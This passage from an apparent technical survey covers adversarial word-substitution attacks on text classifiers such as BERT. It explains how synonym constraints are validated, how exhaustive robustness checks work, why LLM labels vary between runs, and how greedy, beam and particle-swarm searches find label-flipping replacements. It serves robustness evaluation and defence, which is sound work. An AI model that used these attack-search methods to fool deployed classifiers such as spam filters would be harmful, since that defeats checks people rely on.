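With two labels, 55.4% is close to guessing. BAE and CLARE both take their candidates from masked language models. Results for the last four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from those for the original texts. One of these attacks, FGA, is from Jia and colleagues' paper, so "label-preserving" seems a roughly accurate description of their rules on short sentiment texts.

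Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. They count an attack as valid only if every replacement preserves the meaning, and they treat the replacements as independent. If 24% of single replacements pass, an attack with two replacements passes 0.24² = 6% of the time, and one with three passes 1.4% of the time. This estimate is compatible with the 85.9% in the table because a review can lose part of its meaning and still be plainly negative. For a sentiment classifier, the replacements only have to preserve the review's label, but a task that depends on finer distinctions would allow less change in meaning.

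The altered texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study did badly on the other aims. Participants suspected a computer's involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals, and rated how well the meaning was preserved at 2.11 out of 4. They saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in 17.7%. Changing more words made texts less clear and more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label, so capping the share of words changed does little to preserve the label.

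Carefully tuning an attack's settings can help preserve meaning. *PromptRobust* (2023) describes such tuning for attacks on the instructions given to language models. Five volunteers judged at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable.

### Too loose and too tight

If the constraints admit a replacement that changes a document's correct label, no classifier can be both robust on that document and right about every text in its admissible set. For example, the invented restaurant review "The waiter was never rude" is positive, but replacing "rude" with "polite" makes it negative. If the constraints allow that replacement, a classifier that correctly predicts "negative" for the variant fails the robustness check, while one that wrongly predicts "positive" for it passes.

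Tight constraints cause the opposite error by excluding replacements that keep the meaning. Suppose the document is "The acting is superb", and a high word threshold excludes "excellent" and "magnificent" and leaves no other candidates. A classifier that labels "The acting is excellent" as negative still counts as robust on this document. Hauser and colleagues object to the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds because Morris and colleagues chose values at which people agree on average, which discards all the replacements that people accepted at lower scores. Part of the fall in attack success may therefore come from removing good variants. The remaining variants can also be poor. In Morris and colleagues' own example of a flip under the strict rules, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" becomes "Skip the films …", a change of inflection.

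Training a classifier to withstand loosely defined replacements can make it ignore changes that matter to the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes this problem in classifiers trained to withstand any numerical change to the input below a fixed size. These classifiers became more vulnerable to small changes that alter the correct label than classifiers without this training.

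Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same effect in text. They trained BERT on MNLI with the *SAFER* method, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But antonym attacks, which swap one word for its antonym and succeed if the prediction stays the same, rose in success rate from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. On a separate task, detecting duplicate questions, a BERT model labeled "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" a duplicate of a question about their main difference, with 97.6% confidence.

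Antonyms do not always change the correct label, so Chen and colleagues chose tasks where they usually do. The high starting rate of 56% shows that ordinary training had already left the models insensitive to many antonyms. The candidate list may also have contributed to the increase, because the synonyms came from plain GloVe vectors, not counter-fitted ones, and some may have been antonyms that the models were trained to ignore. When the researchers also trained BERT to separate antonym examples from the originals, its antonym rate fell to about 35%, but its synonym rate was about 26%, well above the 11% from *SAFER*.

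### An exact claim about an imperfect set

A claim about admissible replacements concerns a stated set of texts and is exactly true or false of that set, provided the tester publishes everything others need to rebuild it. This answers the objection that, since no constraint guarantees the same meaning, such a claim is never about synonyms, which are what most readers care about. For example, whether the five-word review is robust at r = 1 does not depend on whether anyone considers "stirring" a synonym for "moving".

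But the set can be exact without being relevant. Someone who wants to know whether rewording can get spam past a filter needs to know how many genuine rewordings the set leaves out and how many of its texts are not rewordings. The proof establishes neither number. Having people label the texts can show how many are not rewordings, and trying several thresholds gives some idea of how many genuine rewordings are missing.

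La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object more broadly that swapping words one for one covers only a small part of language, a problem that better thresholds would not fix. A classifier that is robust on "the movie was good" will handle "the film was nice", but it may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing against linguistic rules, such as negation, that generate new texts with known labels. A classifier passes if its average performance on these texts is at most a small margin below its usual performance. This definition allows the correct label to change, as it should under negation. However, an average can hide individual failures, and the definition relies on an idealised judge to decide which texts belong to the task.

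They also compared small networks trained normally with networks trained to be provably robust to small changes in the word vectors. On reviews with negation, simple fully connected networks scored 40% after normal training and 39% or 42% after robust training, depending on the size of the changes. On reviews that mix praise and criticism, robust training lowered accuracy from 47% to 29% or 28%. Convolutional networks improved on negation from 38% to 50% or 47%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. BERT, with no robust training, reached 79% on negation. On these tests, learning from large amounts of ordinary text seems to matter more than robustness to nearby words.

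### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT and three English teachers compare the same news titles before and after an attack, with 100 pairs per attack, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each attacked title kept the original's meaning.

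| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT's ratings were more lenient every time, so a threshold based on them would admit more doubtful variants. BAE was rated best here but worst by Hauser and colleagues' crowdworkers. This may be because the teachers read whole titles, while the crowdworkers judged one highlighted word at a time.

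Newer language-model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and the model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. Agreement was 0.634 between the two people, and 0.680 and 0.639 between each person and the model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o's rating on a five-point scale matched the rounded average of three people's ratings in 83% of cases.

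High agreement is weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy when almost every text passes. The judge in *Brittlebench* rejected only 5 of 2,400 altered benchmark questions, so those questions hardly tested its ability to detect a changed meaning. Attacks that search for a changed prediction produce far more texts whose meaning may have changed. *perturber* (2026) identifies a related risk, that a judge may accept texts because they are nearly identical, so it reports how much each text changed alongside the verdicts of its judge, Llama-3.3-70B, on 313 pairs. Word replacements always carry this risk, since a single antonym can change the meaning while leaving the rest of the text untouched.

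### Validating the constraints

A tester can measure how well a set of constraints preserves labels with a modest amount of human work.

1. Fix the rules completely, including the candidate list, the vector file, the encoder and its version, every threshold and the budget.
2. Draw variants at random from the admissible sets of many documents. If the check found flips, sample those separately. Flips are not typical variants, because attacks tend to favour less similar words, as Hauser and colleagues observed. Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues had people rate only flips, so their figures do not describe the average member of an admissible set.
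3. Mix in some untouched originals and some texts with an obviously changed label. Ask at least three people to label each text from the classifier's own list of labels, with "cannot tell" as an extra option. Nobody should see two versions of the same document.
4. Report the share of variants that keep the original's label, next to the share of untouched originals that people label correctly. If 90 of 100 random variants keep the label, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. Even if all 100 do, up to about 3% of the variants could still have a different label.
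5. Repeat the robustness check at two or three thresholds and report every verdict.

A language model can extend the labelling to thousands of texts if it first passes a test on texts with known labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a test in which the model should change its verdict when a rewrite reverses the correct label and keep it when a paraphrase preserves the meaning. For word replacements, the rewrites should include single-word changes, which are easy to overlook.

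The five-word review shows why the last step of the procedure matters. Suppose the candidates in the original table have these similarities to the words they replace: "movie" 0.95, "humorous" 0.92, "touching" 0.88, "amusing" 0.85, "picture" 0.75 and "stirring" 0.72.

| Minimum similarity | Candidates left | Texts in the admissible set, with no budget | Largest safe budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | all six | 27 | 1 |
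| 0.8 | movie, humorous, touching, amusing | 12 | 2 |
| 0.9 | movie, humorous | 4 | no limit |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier is robust on the review no matter how many words may be replaced, but only four texts remain, and "touching", a good synonym for "moving", is excluded. People would probably read all 27 texts allowed by the lowest threshold as praise. If so, none of those replacements changes the correct label, and the tester should first report the result at that threshold, which is that the classifier is robust to one replacement but not to two.

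## Checking every admissible variant

Once the rules define an exact set of texts, the most direct way to find out whether any of them changes the prediction is to run the classifier on all of them. This exhaustive check works for any classifier that takes in text and returns a label, because the tester doesn't need to look inside it. But the number of texts grows very quickly with the replacement budget.

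### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier together with its preprocessing, meaning everything that happens to a text before the network reads it, such as lowercasing, splitting words into pieces and cutting off long texts.
2. Generate the admissible set from the original document. For every choice of up to r positions, try every combination of candidates at those positions and keep the texts that pass the constraints.
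3. Remove duplicates.
4. Run the classifier on the original and then on every variant.
5. Stop at the first variant with a different prediction and save it. If there is none, the document is robust at r.
6. Keep a log from which another person can repeat the check. It should hold the frozen files and their versions, the candidate lists, the constraints with their thresholds, and every variant with its scores.

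Duplicates arise in two ways. A database may list the same candidate under two senses of a word, which produces the same text twice. Preprocessing can also turn different texts into the same input. For example, a classifier with a fixed vocabulary may replace every unknown word with the same marker, so two rare candidates produce the same input to the network. The tester can then run the network once for both, provided the log lists both texts.

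It makes sense to test variants with one replacement first, then those with two, and so on, because if the first flip has k replacements, the largest safe budget is k − 1. Yang and colleagues also suggest sorting the positions by how much the classifier's score changes when each word's vector changes slightly, and starting with the most sensitive. In the film review, a check that starts the two-word variants with those containing "stirring" finds a flip at once. A good order doesn't shorten the check on a robust document, because every variant has to be run.

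Yang and colleagues point out that the complete list of variants is a checkable proof. At r = 1, the log for the film review has seven lines, and anyone can recount the texts and rerun the classifier on them. For a log with millions of lines, rerunning a random 1% will expose a systematic fault, such as the wrong preprocessing, but will probably miss a single wrong line.

### Counting the variants

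Suppose a document has m replaceable positions with c candidates each. To make a variant with exactly k replacements, choose k of the m positions, which can be done in C(m, k) ways, and then one of c words at each of them, which gives c^k combinations. The number of such variants is therefore

C(m, k) × c^k.

The film review has m = 3 and c = 2, so the formula gives 3 × 2 = 6, 3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × 8 = 8, as in the earlier table. With 20 positions and five candidates for each, the counts are much larger. The last column assumes a classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second.

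| Replacements (k) | Variants with exactly k | Texts in the admissible set at r = k | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4,750 | 4,851 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 142,500 | 147,351 | 2.5 minutes |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 3,175,476 | 53 minutes |

With no limit on the number of replacements, each of the 20 positions has six options, the original word and five candidates. That makes 6^20 texts, or about 3.7 × 10^15, and checking them all would take about 116,000 years.

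Real candidate lists differ in length, so the number of variants with k replacements is the coefficient of t^k in the product of the factors (1 + c_i t) over all positions i, where c_i is the number of candidates at position i. Adding "flick" to the list for "film" makes the product (1 + 2t)(1 + 2t)(1 + 3t) = 1 + 7t + 16t² + 12t³, which gives 7 variants with one replacement, 16 with two and 12 with three. Comparing these counts with the number of texts generated, before applying constraints and removing duplicates, is a quick test for bugs in the generator.

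Jia and colleagues, who let every word change at once, report a median of 10^31 possible variants per IMDB film review and a maximum of 10^271. A review with about 33 replaceable words and eight possible replacements for each reaches the median. Checking that many variants at a billion texts per second would take about 300 trillion years.

### Why a fixed budget helps, and how much

Yang and colleagues proved that for any fixed r, an exhaustive check takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. They did this by bounding the number of variants. If we go through every way to choose r of the m positions and give each chosen position any of its options, we produce every variant with at most r replacements at least once, because a chosen position may keep its original word. The admissible set therefore has at most C(m, r) × v^r texts, where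 v is the largest number of options at any position, including the original word. This number grows no faster than (nv)^r for a text of n words, and the classifier needs only polynomial time per text.

If at most three words may be replaced (r = 3), doubling the number of replaceable positions multiplies the number of texts to check by roughly eight. Without a limit on replacements, doubling the positions squares the number of texts.

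A polynomial-time check can still take far too long, because the exponent is r. A review with 100 replaceable words and five candidates for each has about 20 million variants with three replacements and 2.45 billion with four. At 1,000 texts per second, the check would take about six hours at r = 3 and four weeks at r = 4.

The theorem also does not apply if the budget is a percentage of the text, as in many attacks, because r then grows with the text's length. A 10% cap allows two replacements among 20 positions, which gives 4,750 variants with exactly two replacements. Among 100 positions it allows ten, which gives about 1.7 × 10^20 variants with exactly ten.

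Yang and colleagues classify the complexity of the problem without a fixed budget. Deciding whether a flip exists is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof, here the flip itself, that a computer can check quickly. Deciding that no flip exists is in coNP, the class for which a "no" has such a proof. Finding the flip with the fewest replacements is NP-hard, and counting all flips is #P-hard, which is thought to be harder still. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems.

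These classes describe neural networks in general, but a particular classifier may be much easier to check. For the film review, choosing the lowest-weighted word at each position gives "a stirring and amusing movie", whose score of −0.75 is the minimum over all 27 texts, so adding up the weights once replaces 27 runs of the classifier. Methods that prove robustness without listing the variants also use the classifier's structure.

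### Exhaustive results for BERT

Yang and colleagues exhaustively checked 200 randomly sampled test texts per dataset. They took candidates from HowNet, ranked them by word-vector similarity and kept at most five per position. They tested BERT and a BiLSTM, a smaller network that processes a text word by word in both directions. The datasets were MR (single sentences from film reviews, 20 words on average), IMDB (full film reviews, 215 words on average) and SNLI (sentence pairs in which only the second sentence, eight words on average, may change). The table gives the share of texts with no flip.

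| Dataset and classifier | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | 80.00% | 60.00% | 43.50% | 32.50% |
| MR, BiLSTM | 64.00% | 42.00% | 28.00% | 22.00% |
| IMDB, BERT | 87.34% | 74.09% | 61.52% | not run |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.41% | 68.01% | 54.50% | not run |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.57% | 11.99% | 7.63% | 6.42% |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 43.10% | 23.13% | 17.48% | 15.37% |

The MR shares are multiples of 0.5%, as they must be for 200 texts. Most of the IMDB and SNLI shares are not, so Yang and colleagues must have calculated those from a different number of texts.

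At the same budget, long reviews were more robust than short ones, probably because three words are a small part of the evidence in a 215-word review. This advantage depends on setting the budget as a number of words rather than a percentage. When the same team's search could change up to a quarter of the words, it found replacements that changed the prediction for 89.9% of the IMDB reviews that BERT classified correctly.

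Proving that a review is robust takes much longer as r increases. For BERT on IMDB, a proof took an average of 3 seconds at r = 1, 247 seconds at r = 2 and 6,448 seconds, or almost two hours, at r = 3. At r = 3, proving 100 reviews robust would take about a week. When a review did have a flip, the program found one in 8 seconds on average at r = 3. Yang and colleagues did not report r = 4 for IMDB because it took too long. If the time had grown 26-fold again, as it did from r = 2 to r = 3, each robust review would have taken about two days. They finished this work in January 2021 and newer hardware is faster, but with that growth, a computer would have to be 26 times as fast as theirs to check r = 4 in the time they needed for r = 3.

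On short texts the pattern was reversed. For BERT on MR at r = 4, finding a flip took 257 seconds on average and confirming robustness took 46. On SNLI, confirming robustness took 0.01 seconds at r = 1 and 0.04 seconds at r = 4. A sentence with 20 replaceable words and five candidates for each would have more than 30,000 times as many variants to check at r = 4 as at r = 1. The SNLI sentences that remained robust at r = 4 therefore probably had very few replaceable words, which makes their verdicts nearly uninformative.

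### Classifiers with few distinct inputs

Preprocessing can also turn most variants into the same classifier input. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does this for typing errors. It allows one error inside each word, which gives the sentence "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions. Before classification, the system replaces each word with the representative of a group. The groups contain words that typing errors can make indistinguishable, such as "at" and "abet", which can both become "aet". A misspelling goes to the group of the most frequent word it could have come from.

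Only the encoded texts reach the classifier, so only they need checking. Short film-review sentences had 10^97 misspelled versions on average, but 66% of the sentences had a single encoding, and most had fewer than nine. Jones and colleagues could therefore run BERT on every encoding and calculate the exact robust accuracy, the share of texts for which every version gets the right label. Robust accuracy averaged 71.3% over six tasks. A simple search that tested only a small part of the misspelled versions reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 6.6%.

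The approach loses information. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.2% for ordinary BERT to 76.1%. Jones and colleagues write that the approach extends easily to synonyms, but choosing the groups is harder for them. Jia and colleagues found that merging every word with its neighbours, and those with theirs, puts "good" and "bad" in one group. Smaller groups keep such words apart but leave more encodings to check. In the film review, replacing all candidates with the original words would turn the 27 texts into one, which scores 1.05. The classifier would then be robust on the review at any budget but could no longer distinguish "moving" from "stirring".

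### Faults that leave variants unchecked

A check meant to be exhaustive can miss part of the admissible set without raising an error. The program finishes, finds no flip and reports that the document is robust.

Length limits are easy to overlook. BERT reads at most 512 word pieces, while the longest IMDB reviews run to about 2,000 words, and software often cuts off the rest. A replacement after the cut never reaches the network, so it cannot change the prediction. Suppose the test software cuts the film review to its first four words, "a moving and funny". The check at r = 1 then finds no flip, even if "flick" is on the list. But "a moving and funny flick" scores −0.05 when the classifier reads all five words. The verdict is therefore wrong if the classifier in use reads the whole text. If that classifier has the same cut, the verdict is correct but applies only to the first four words.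 Comparing the number of variants with the number of distinct inputs after preprocessing reveals the problem.

Constraints that depend on the order of replacements cause a different gap in the check. A program that replaces words from left to right and tests the text after each replacement never generates the earlier example "a moving and amusing picture", because an attack can reach that text only by changing "film" before "funny". The program should apply the constraints to the finished text instead. If a one-word variant fails a similarity test, the program should still generate the variants built from it, since a second replacement can raise the similarity again.

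A cap on the candidate list is harmless if it is stated in the claim. Yang and colleagues' results apply to five candidates per position, and readers can judge them on that basis. Problems arise when a program applies a default limit that the tester hasn't noticed, or when two words are equally similar and the sorting routine drops one of them. Saving the final lists as well as the settings prevents both problems. Some programs also limit the total number of variants. Jones and colleagues stopped at 10,000 encodings and counted the 0.009% of test texts above that limit as failures; counting them as robust would have been an error.

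The check also needs a rule for ties, because Huang and colleagues' condition counts a tie for the highest score as robust, but a program that has to output one label may output the other. Rounding can also hide a flip. If "film" had a candidate with weight −0.95, the variant's exact score would be 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.95 − 0.85 = 0, which is a flip because the classifier predicts "positive" only above 0. On a computer with standard 64-bit numbers, the same sum in the same order comes out at about 10^−16, so the program predicts "positive". The log should include the smallest gap between the winning score and the next one. If that gap is no larger than the rounding error, the check doesn't settle whether the document is robust, unless the claim covers only one exact piece of software.

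### Labels that change between runs

The definition of robustness assumes that a classifier always gives the same text the same label. A language model asked to name a label can label the same document differently on two runs, and so fail even at r = 0, where every classifier should pass.

Testers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Labels can still vary:

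- *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) describes a test in which three models sorted German survey answers into categories twice, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. Only Mistral NeMo gave identical labels both times. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close.
- In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language-model judge repeated its own labels on 93% to 97% of items at temperature 0.
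- Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had models label 115 uses of the word "like" by their function in conversation. On a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means chance agreement, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite scored 1 at temperatures 0 and 0.5. GLM-5.1 scored 0.89 to 0.92 at temperatures from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking about 0.77 to 0.80.

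Whole answers vary more than labels. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 gave a different answer about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B.

If rerunning the classifier on the same text changes 5% of labels, about five of 100 one-word variants will get different labels in two passes. From a single pass, you can't distinguish these changes from real flips, and you can miss a real flip if the model happens to return the original label.

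Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains this variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

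In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts and measured how the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, and larger batches caused larger shifts. The pattern was similar for all the models and processors they tried. Mid-range probabilities shift more because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. With two labels whose scores differ by d, the first label's probability is 1/(1 + e^−d). Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. At temperature 0, the label changes only when the disturbance is larger than the gap between the scores, so the variants at risk are those with nearly tied scores. A tester who records the label probabilities can find these variants and rerun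 them. There may be many for a borderline document and none for one that the model classifies with confidence.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to control. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. Many of these models also don't let the user set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for such models, while DeepSeek's accepts but ignores it.

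### What to fix for a prompted model

The prompt is part of the classifier, so the tester has to keep its exact wording, any examples in it, and the rule that converts the model's answer into a label fixed. Changing the label names can also change the predictions. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, the judge's agreement with its earlier labels fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, on the scale where 1 is perfect, when neutral codes replaced the label names and the definitions stayed the same. Each variant should go in a separate request with no earlier conversation, as in Tichý and colleagues' tool, because earlier variants might otherwise influence the model's answer.

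A strictly exhaustive check requires a model that runs on hardware the tester controls. The tester can then freeze the weights, software versions, processor type and number format. They should also keep the batches identical from run to run, or use software whose results do not depend on batch size. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers with standard software and only one with batch-independent software. It puts the loss of speed from deterministic operation at roughly 33%. Comparing the probabilities of the label names directly, instead of letting the model write an answer, also avoids generating long text, where small differences can grow.

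Users do not have this control over a model they can reach only through a company's servers. The company may even replace the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint that helps users notice such changes. The log should record it if available, along with the date, the provider, the settings and the full output of each request, much as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends. It should also record failed requests, because a program that skips them leaves those variants unchecked. In Tichý and colleagues' tests, 28 of 345 answers from GLM-5.1 failed at temperature 1.5, mostly because they were not in the required format.

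With a hosted model, the tester should run the original document about 20 times before starting, and again at intervals during the check. If the label varies, the document is unstable even without replacements. If the label is steady, the tester can rerun each apparent flip equally often and keep those that persist. If no variant appears to flip the label, the tester can claim that every variant received the original label in one run on a stated date. Taking the majority label over 20 runs of every variant gives stronger evidence, but for 20 positions with five candidates each at r = 2, it requires 97,020 requests instead of 4,851, and the result is still a statistical estimate.

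## What a search shows when it finds no flip

When an admissible set is too large to test in full, testers usually use a heuristic search instead. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines such a search as a procedure that assigns each text a set of at most K candidates, which it may choose with knowledge of the classifier. A search that finds no flip has therefore checked at most K variants, which for long texts is always a tiny fraction of the admissible set. Even 20,000 runs of the classifier cover only two in every 10^27 variants of Jia and colleagues' median film review. Whether the failure to find a flip means anything depends on how the search picks its variants.

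### Greedy search by word importance

The common search that takes the least compute changes one word at a time, starting with the words that matter most to the prediction. TextFooler and PWWS both work this way.

1. Measure the importance of each word. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the current label falls. Other versions replace the word with an "unknown word" marker, or use the gradient, which estimates the score's sensitivity to every word at once.
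2. Sort the words by importance.
3. At the most important word, run the classifier on every admissible candidate and keep the one that lowers the score most.
4. Keep that replacement and move to the next word. Stop when the prediction changes, the replacement budget is used up or no words are left.

A document with 20 replaceable words and five candidates for each has more than three million variants at r = 4. A search runs the classifier 20 times to rank the words, then tests 20 of those variants.

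The ranking can put the wrong word first. Take the five-word review at r = 1, with "flick" on the list. Deleting "moving" lowers the score by 1.0, "funny" by 0.8 and "film" by only 0.1. The search therefore tries the two candidates for "moving", gets scores of 0.65 and 0.25, and stops. It never tries "a moving and funny flick", which scores −0.05. Deleting a word measures how much the classifier relies on it, which can be very different from how much its worst replacement lowers the score. PWWS tries to correct for this by multiplying each word's importance by the largest drop that any of its candidates causes, but "film" still comes last, with 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 against 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 for "moving".

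A greedy search can also fail because replacements interact. Suppose another classifier gives a two-word review a score of 0.6, and again predicts "positive" above 0. Each word has one candidate replacement. Replacing either word alone raises the score to 0.7, but replacing both lowers it to −0.1. A search that accepts only steps that lower the score rejects both single replacements and stops, so it misses the flip even though there are only three variants. This cannot happen with the five-word review, because its classifier adds up the words' weights independently.

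Current attacks still use this acceptance rule. The pseudocode in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) keeps a synonym only if it gives a lower probability than the best text so far. The greedy search that Yoo and colleagues implemented instead takes the best available replacement even when the score gets worse, so its score would go from 0.6 to 0.7 and then to −0.1.

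Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, found the same problem outside text classification. They studied software that infers a small program from a few input-output examples, and searched for corrupted examples that make it infer the wrong program. In some tasks, an attacker has to corrupt two examples to change the inferred program, and corrupting only one has no visible effect. A greedy search missed every two-example attack on these tasks. A beam search that kept 32 partial attacks at each step found the same attacks as an exact search. Si and Zhang warn that researchers who report only greedy attacks can wrongly conclude that a task is robust.

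A failed greedy search can rule out a flip under one condition, submodularity, which means that a replacement helps the attacker less when other words have already changed. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that attacks on some text classifiers meet this condition under simplifying assumptions. A greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest drop in score that any choice of r replacements could achieve. So if the greedy search lowers the score by 0.5, no r replacements can lower it by more than 0.5/0.63, or about 0.79. A document with an original score of 1.0 would then have no flip.

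The two-word review breaks this condition because its second replacement has a much larger effect after the first. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular. Approximate submodularity is too weak for a proof, so the guarantee explains why greedy searches often do well but doesn't settle whether a flip exists for a particular document.

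### Beam, genetic and particle-swarm search

A beam search runs the classifier on every one-word variant and keeps the b variants with the lowest scores, where b is the beam width. It then makes every further one-word change to each of those, again keeps the b with the lowest scores, and continues until it finds a flip or runs out of replacements. With b = 1, this is a greedy search over all words, with no ranking beforehand.

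The wider search costs more but still covers little of the set. These are the largest numbers of classifier runs for 20 positions with five candidates each, at r = 4:

| Method | Classifier runs |
|---|---|
| Greedy by word importance | 40 |
| Greedy over all words | 370 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 2,260 |
| Exhaustive check | 3,175,476 |

A beam search finds the flip in the two-word review because both single replacements fit in the beam, but in a longer document they may not fit. Suppose the review has 18 more words, each with one candidate that lowers the score by 0.01, and r = 2. After the first step, 18 variants score 0.59 and the two that lead to the flip score 0.7, so a beam of width 8 drops both. The second step tries every pair that includes at least one of the eight surviving replacements. In total, the search tests 144 of the 210 variants and misses the only flip. It would need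 a beam of width 19 to find it.

Genetic and particle-swarm searches rely on random choices to reach texts that a beam search discards. The genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues repeatedly alters and mixes 60 versions of the document. Particle-swarm search, as Yoo and colleagues ran it, also works on 60 texts at a time. It makes one randomly chosen one-word change to each text, then mixes the result with the best version of that text so far and the best version that any of the 60 has reached.

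Because both methods are random, two runs on the same document can test different variants and end differently. Mixing also pulls the texts towards the best ones found so far, so the search may never reach a flip that looks unlike them. Guo and colleagues describe a related weakness in searches that gradually reduce the positions they may change, which can miss a flip that requires changing an excluded position. But they note that if every word stays open to change, the space becomes too large to cover well. Their method starts from a known flip and looks for a better one, so it can't help with a document where no flip has been found.

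### Ten searches of the same set

Yoo and colleagues compared ten search methods using the same candidate words and constraints. The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews with word-vector candidates. A query is one run of the classifier. The averages include only searches that succeeded.

| Search | Documents with a flip found | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
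| Greedy, ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 55 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy, ranked by PWWS | 35.3% | 259 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Greedy over all words | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

(The other two searches, greedy with unknown-word ranking and beam of width 4, found 33.2% and 42.0%.)

The gradient-ranked search found no flip in 66.8% of the reviews. Particle swarm found flips in 14 percentage points more, so at least 21% of the gradient search's failures were on reviews that do have a flip. The share could be higher, because particle swarm misses flips too. Missed flips were more common with the longer HowNet lists, even on single sentences from film reviews. Ranking by deletion found flips in 53.6% of those sentences and particle swarm in 82.4%, so at least 62% of the deletion search's failures were on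 sentences that do have a flip.

When the admissible sets are small, the choice of search method hardly matters. On SNLI with word-vector candidates, all ten methods found flips for 18.3% to 20.1% of the sentence pairs. More elaborate methods are not always better. The genetic search used more queries than the beam search of width 8 in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with a word ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam or particle-swarm search otherwise.

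Berger and colleagues replied in 2021 that simple heuristics suffice. They tested more sophisticated optimization methods on TextAttack's benchmark tasks and found no improvement under the usual constraints. Simple rules that pick a word's nearest neighbours without consulting the classifier had substantial success under those constraints and succeeded almost every time without them, with about a tenth of the queries. They concluded that the tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

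Yoo and colleagues ask which search finds the most flips in a given set, while Berger and colleagues ask whether finding many flips requires a clever search. Yoo and colleagues' own table supports the reply that it does not. Random order alone found flips in 29.9% of the reviews, almost two thirds of what particle swarm achieved with over 300 times as many queries. That is enough to show that a classifier is vulnerable, but anyone who wants to call a particular document robust also has to consider the remaining third, where searches that used more queries made a difference.

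### An attack compared with an exhaustive check

Comparing searches with each other shows only that some miss flips. To measure how many flips a search misses, a tester needs to know which flips exist. Huang and colleagues measured this by running both an attack and an exhaustive check on the same small networks.

The attack was HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose changes. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that one forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate of how much every possible change would increase the classifier's error. HotFlip then uses a beam search to combine the most promising changes. The estimate assumes that the error keeps rising at the rate measured at the original text. This works well for tiny changes, but replacing a letter or a word is a much larger change, and the rate can be quite different at the new text.

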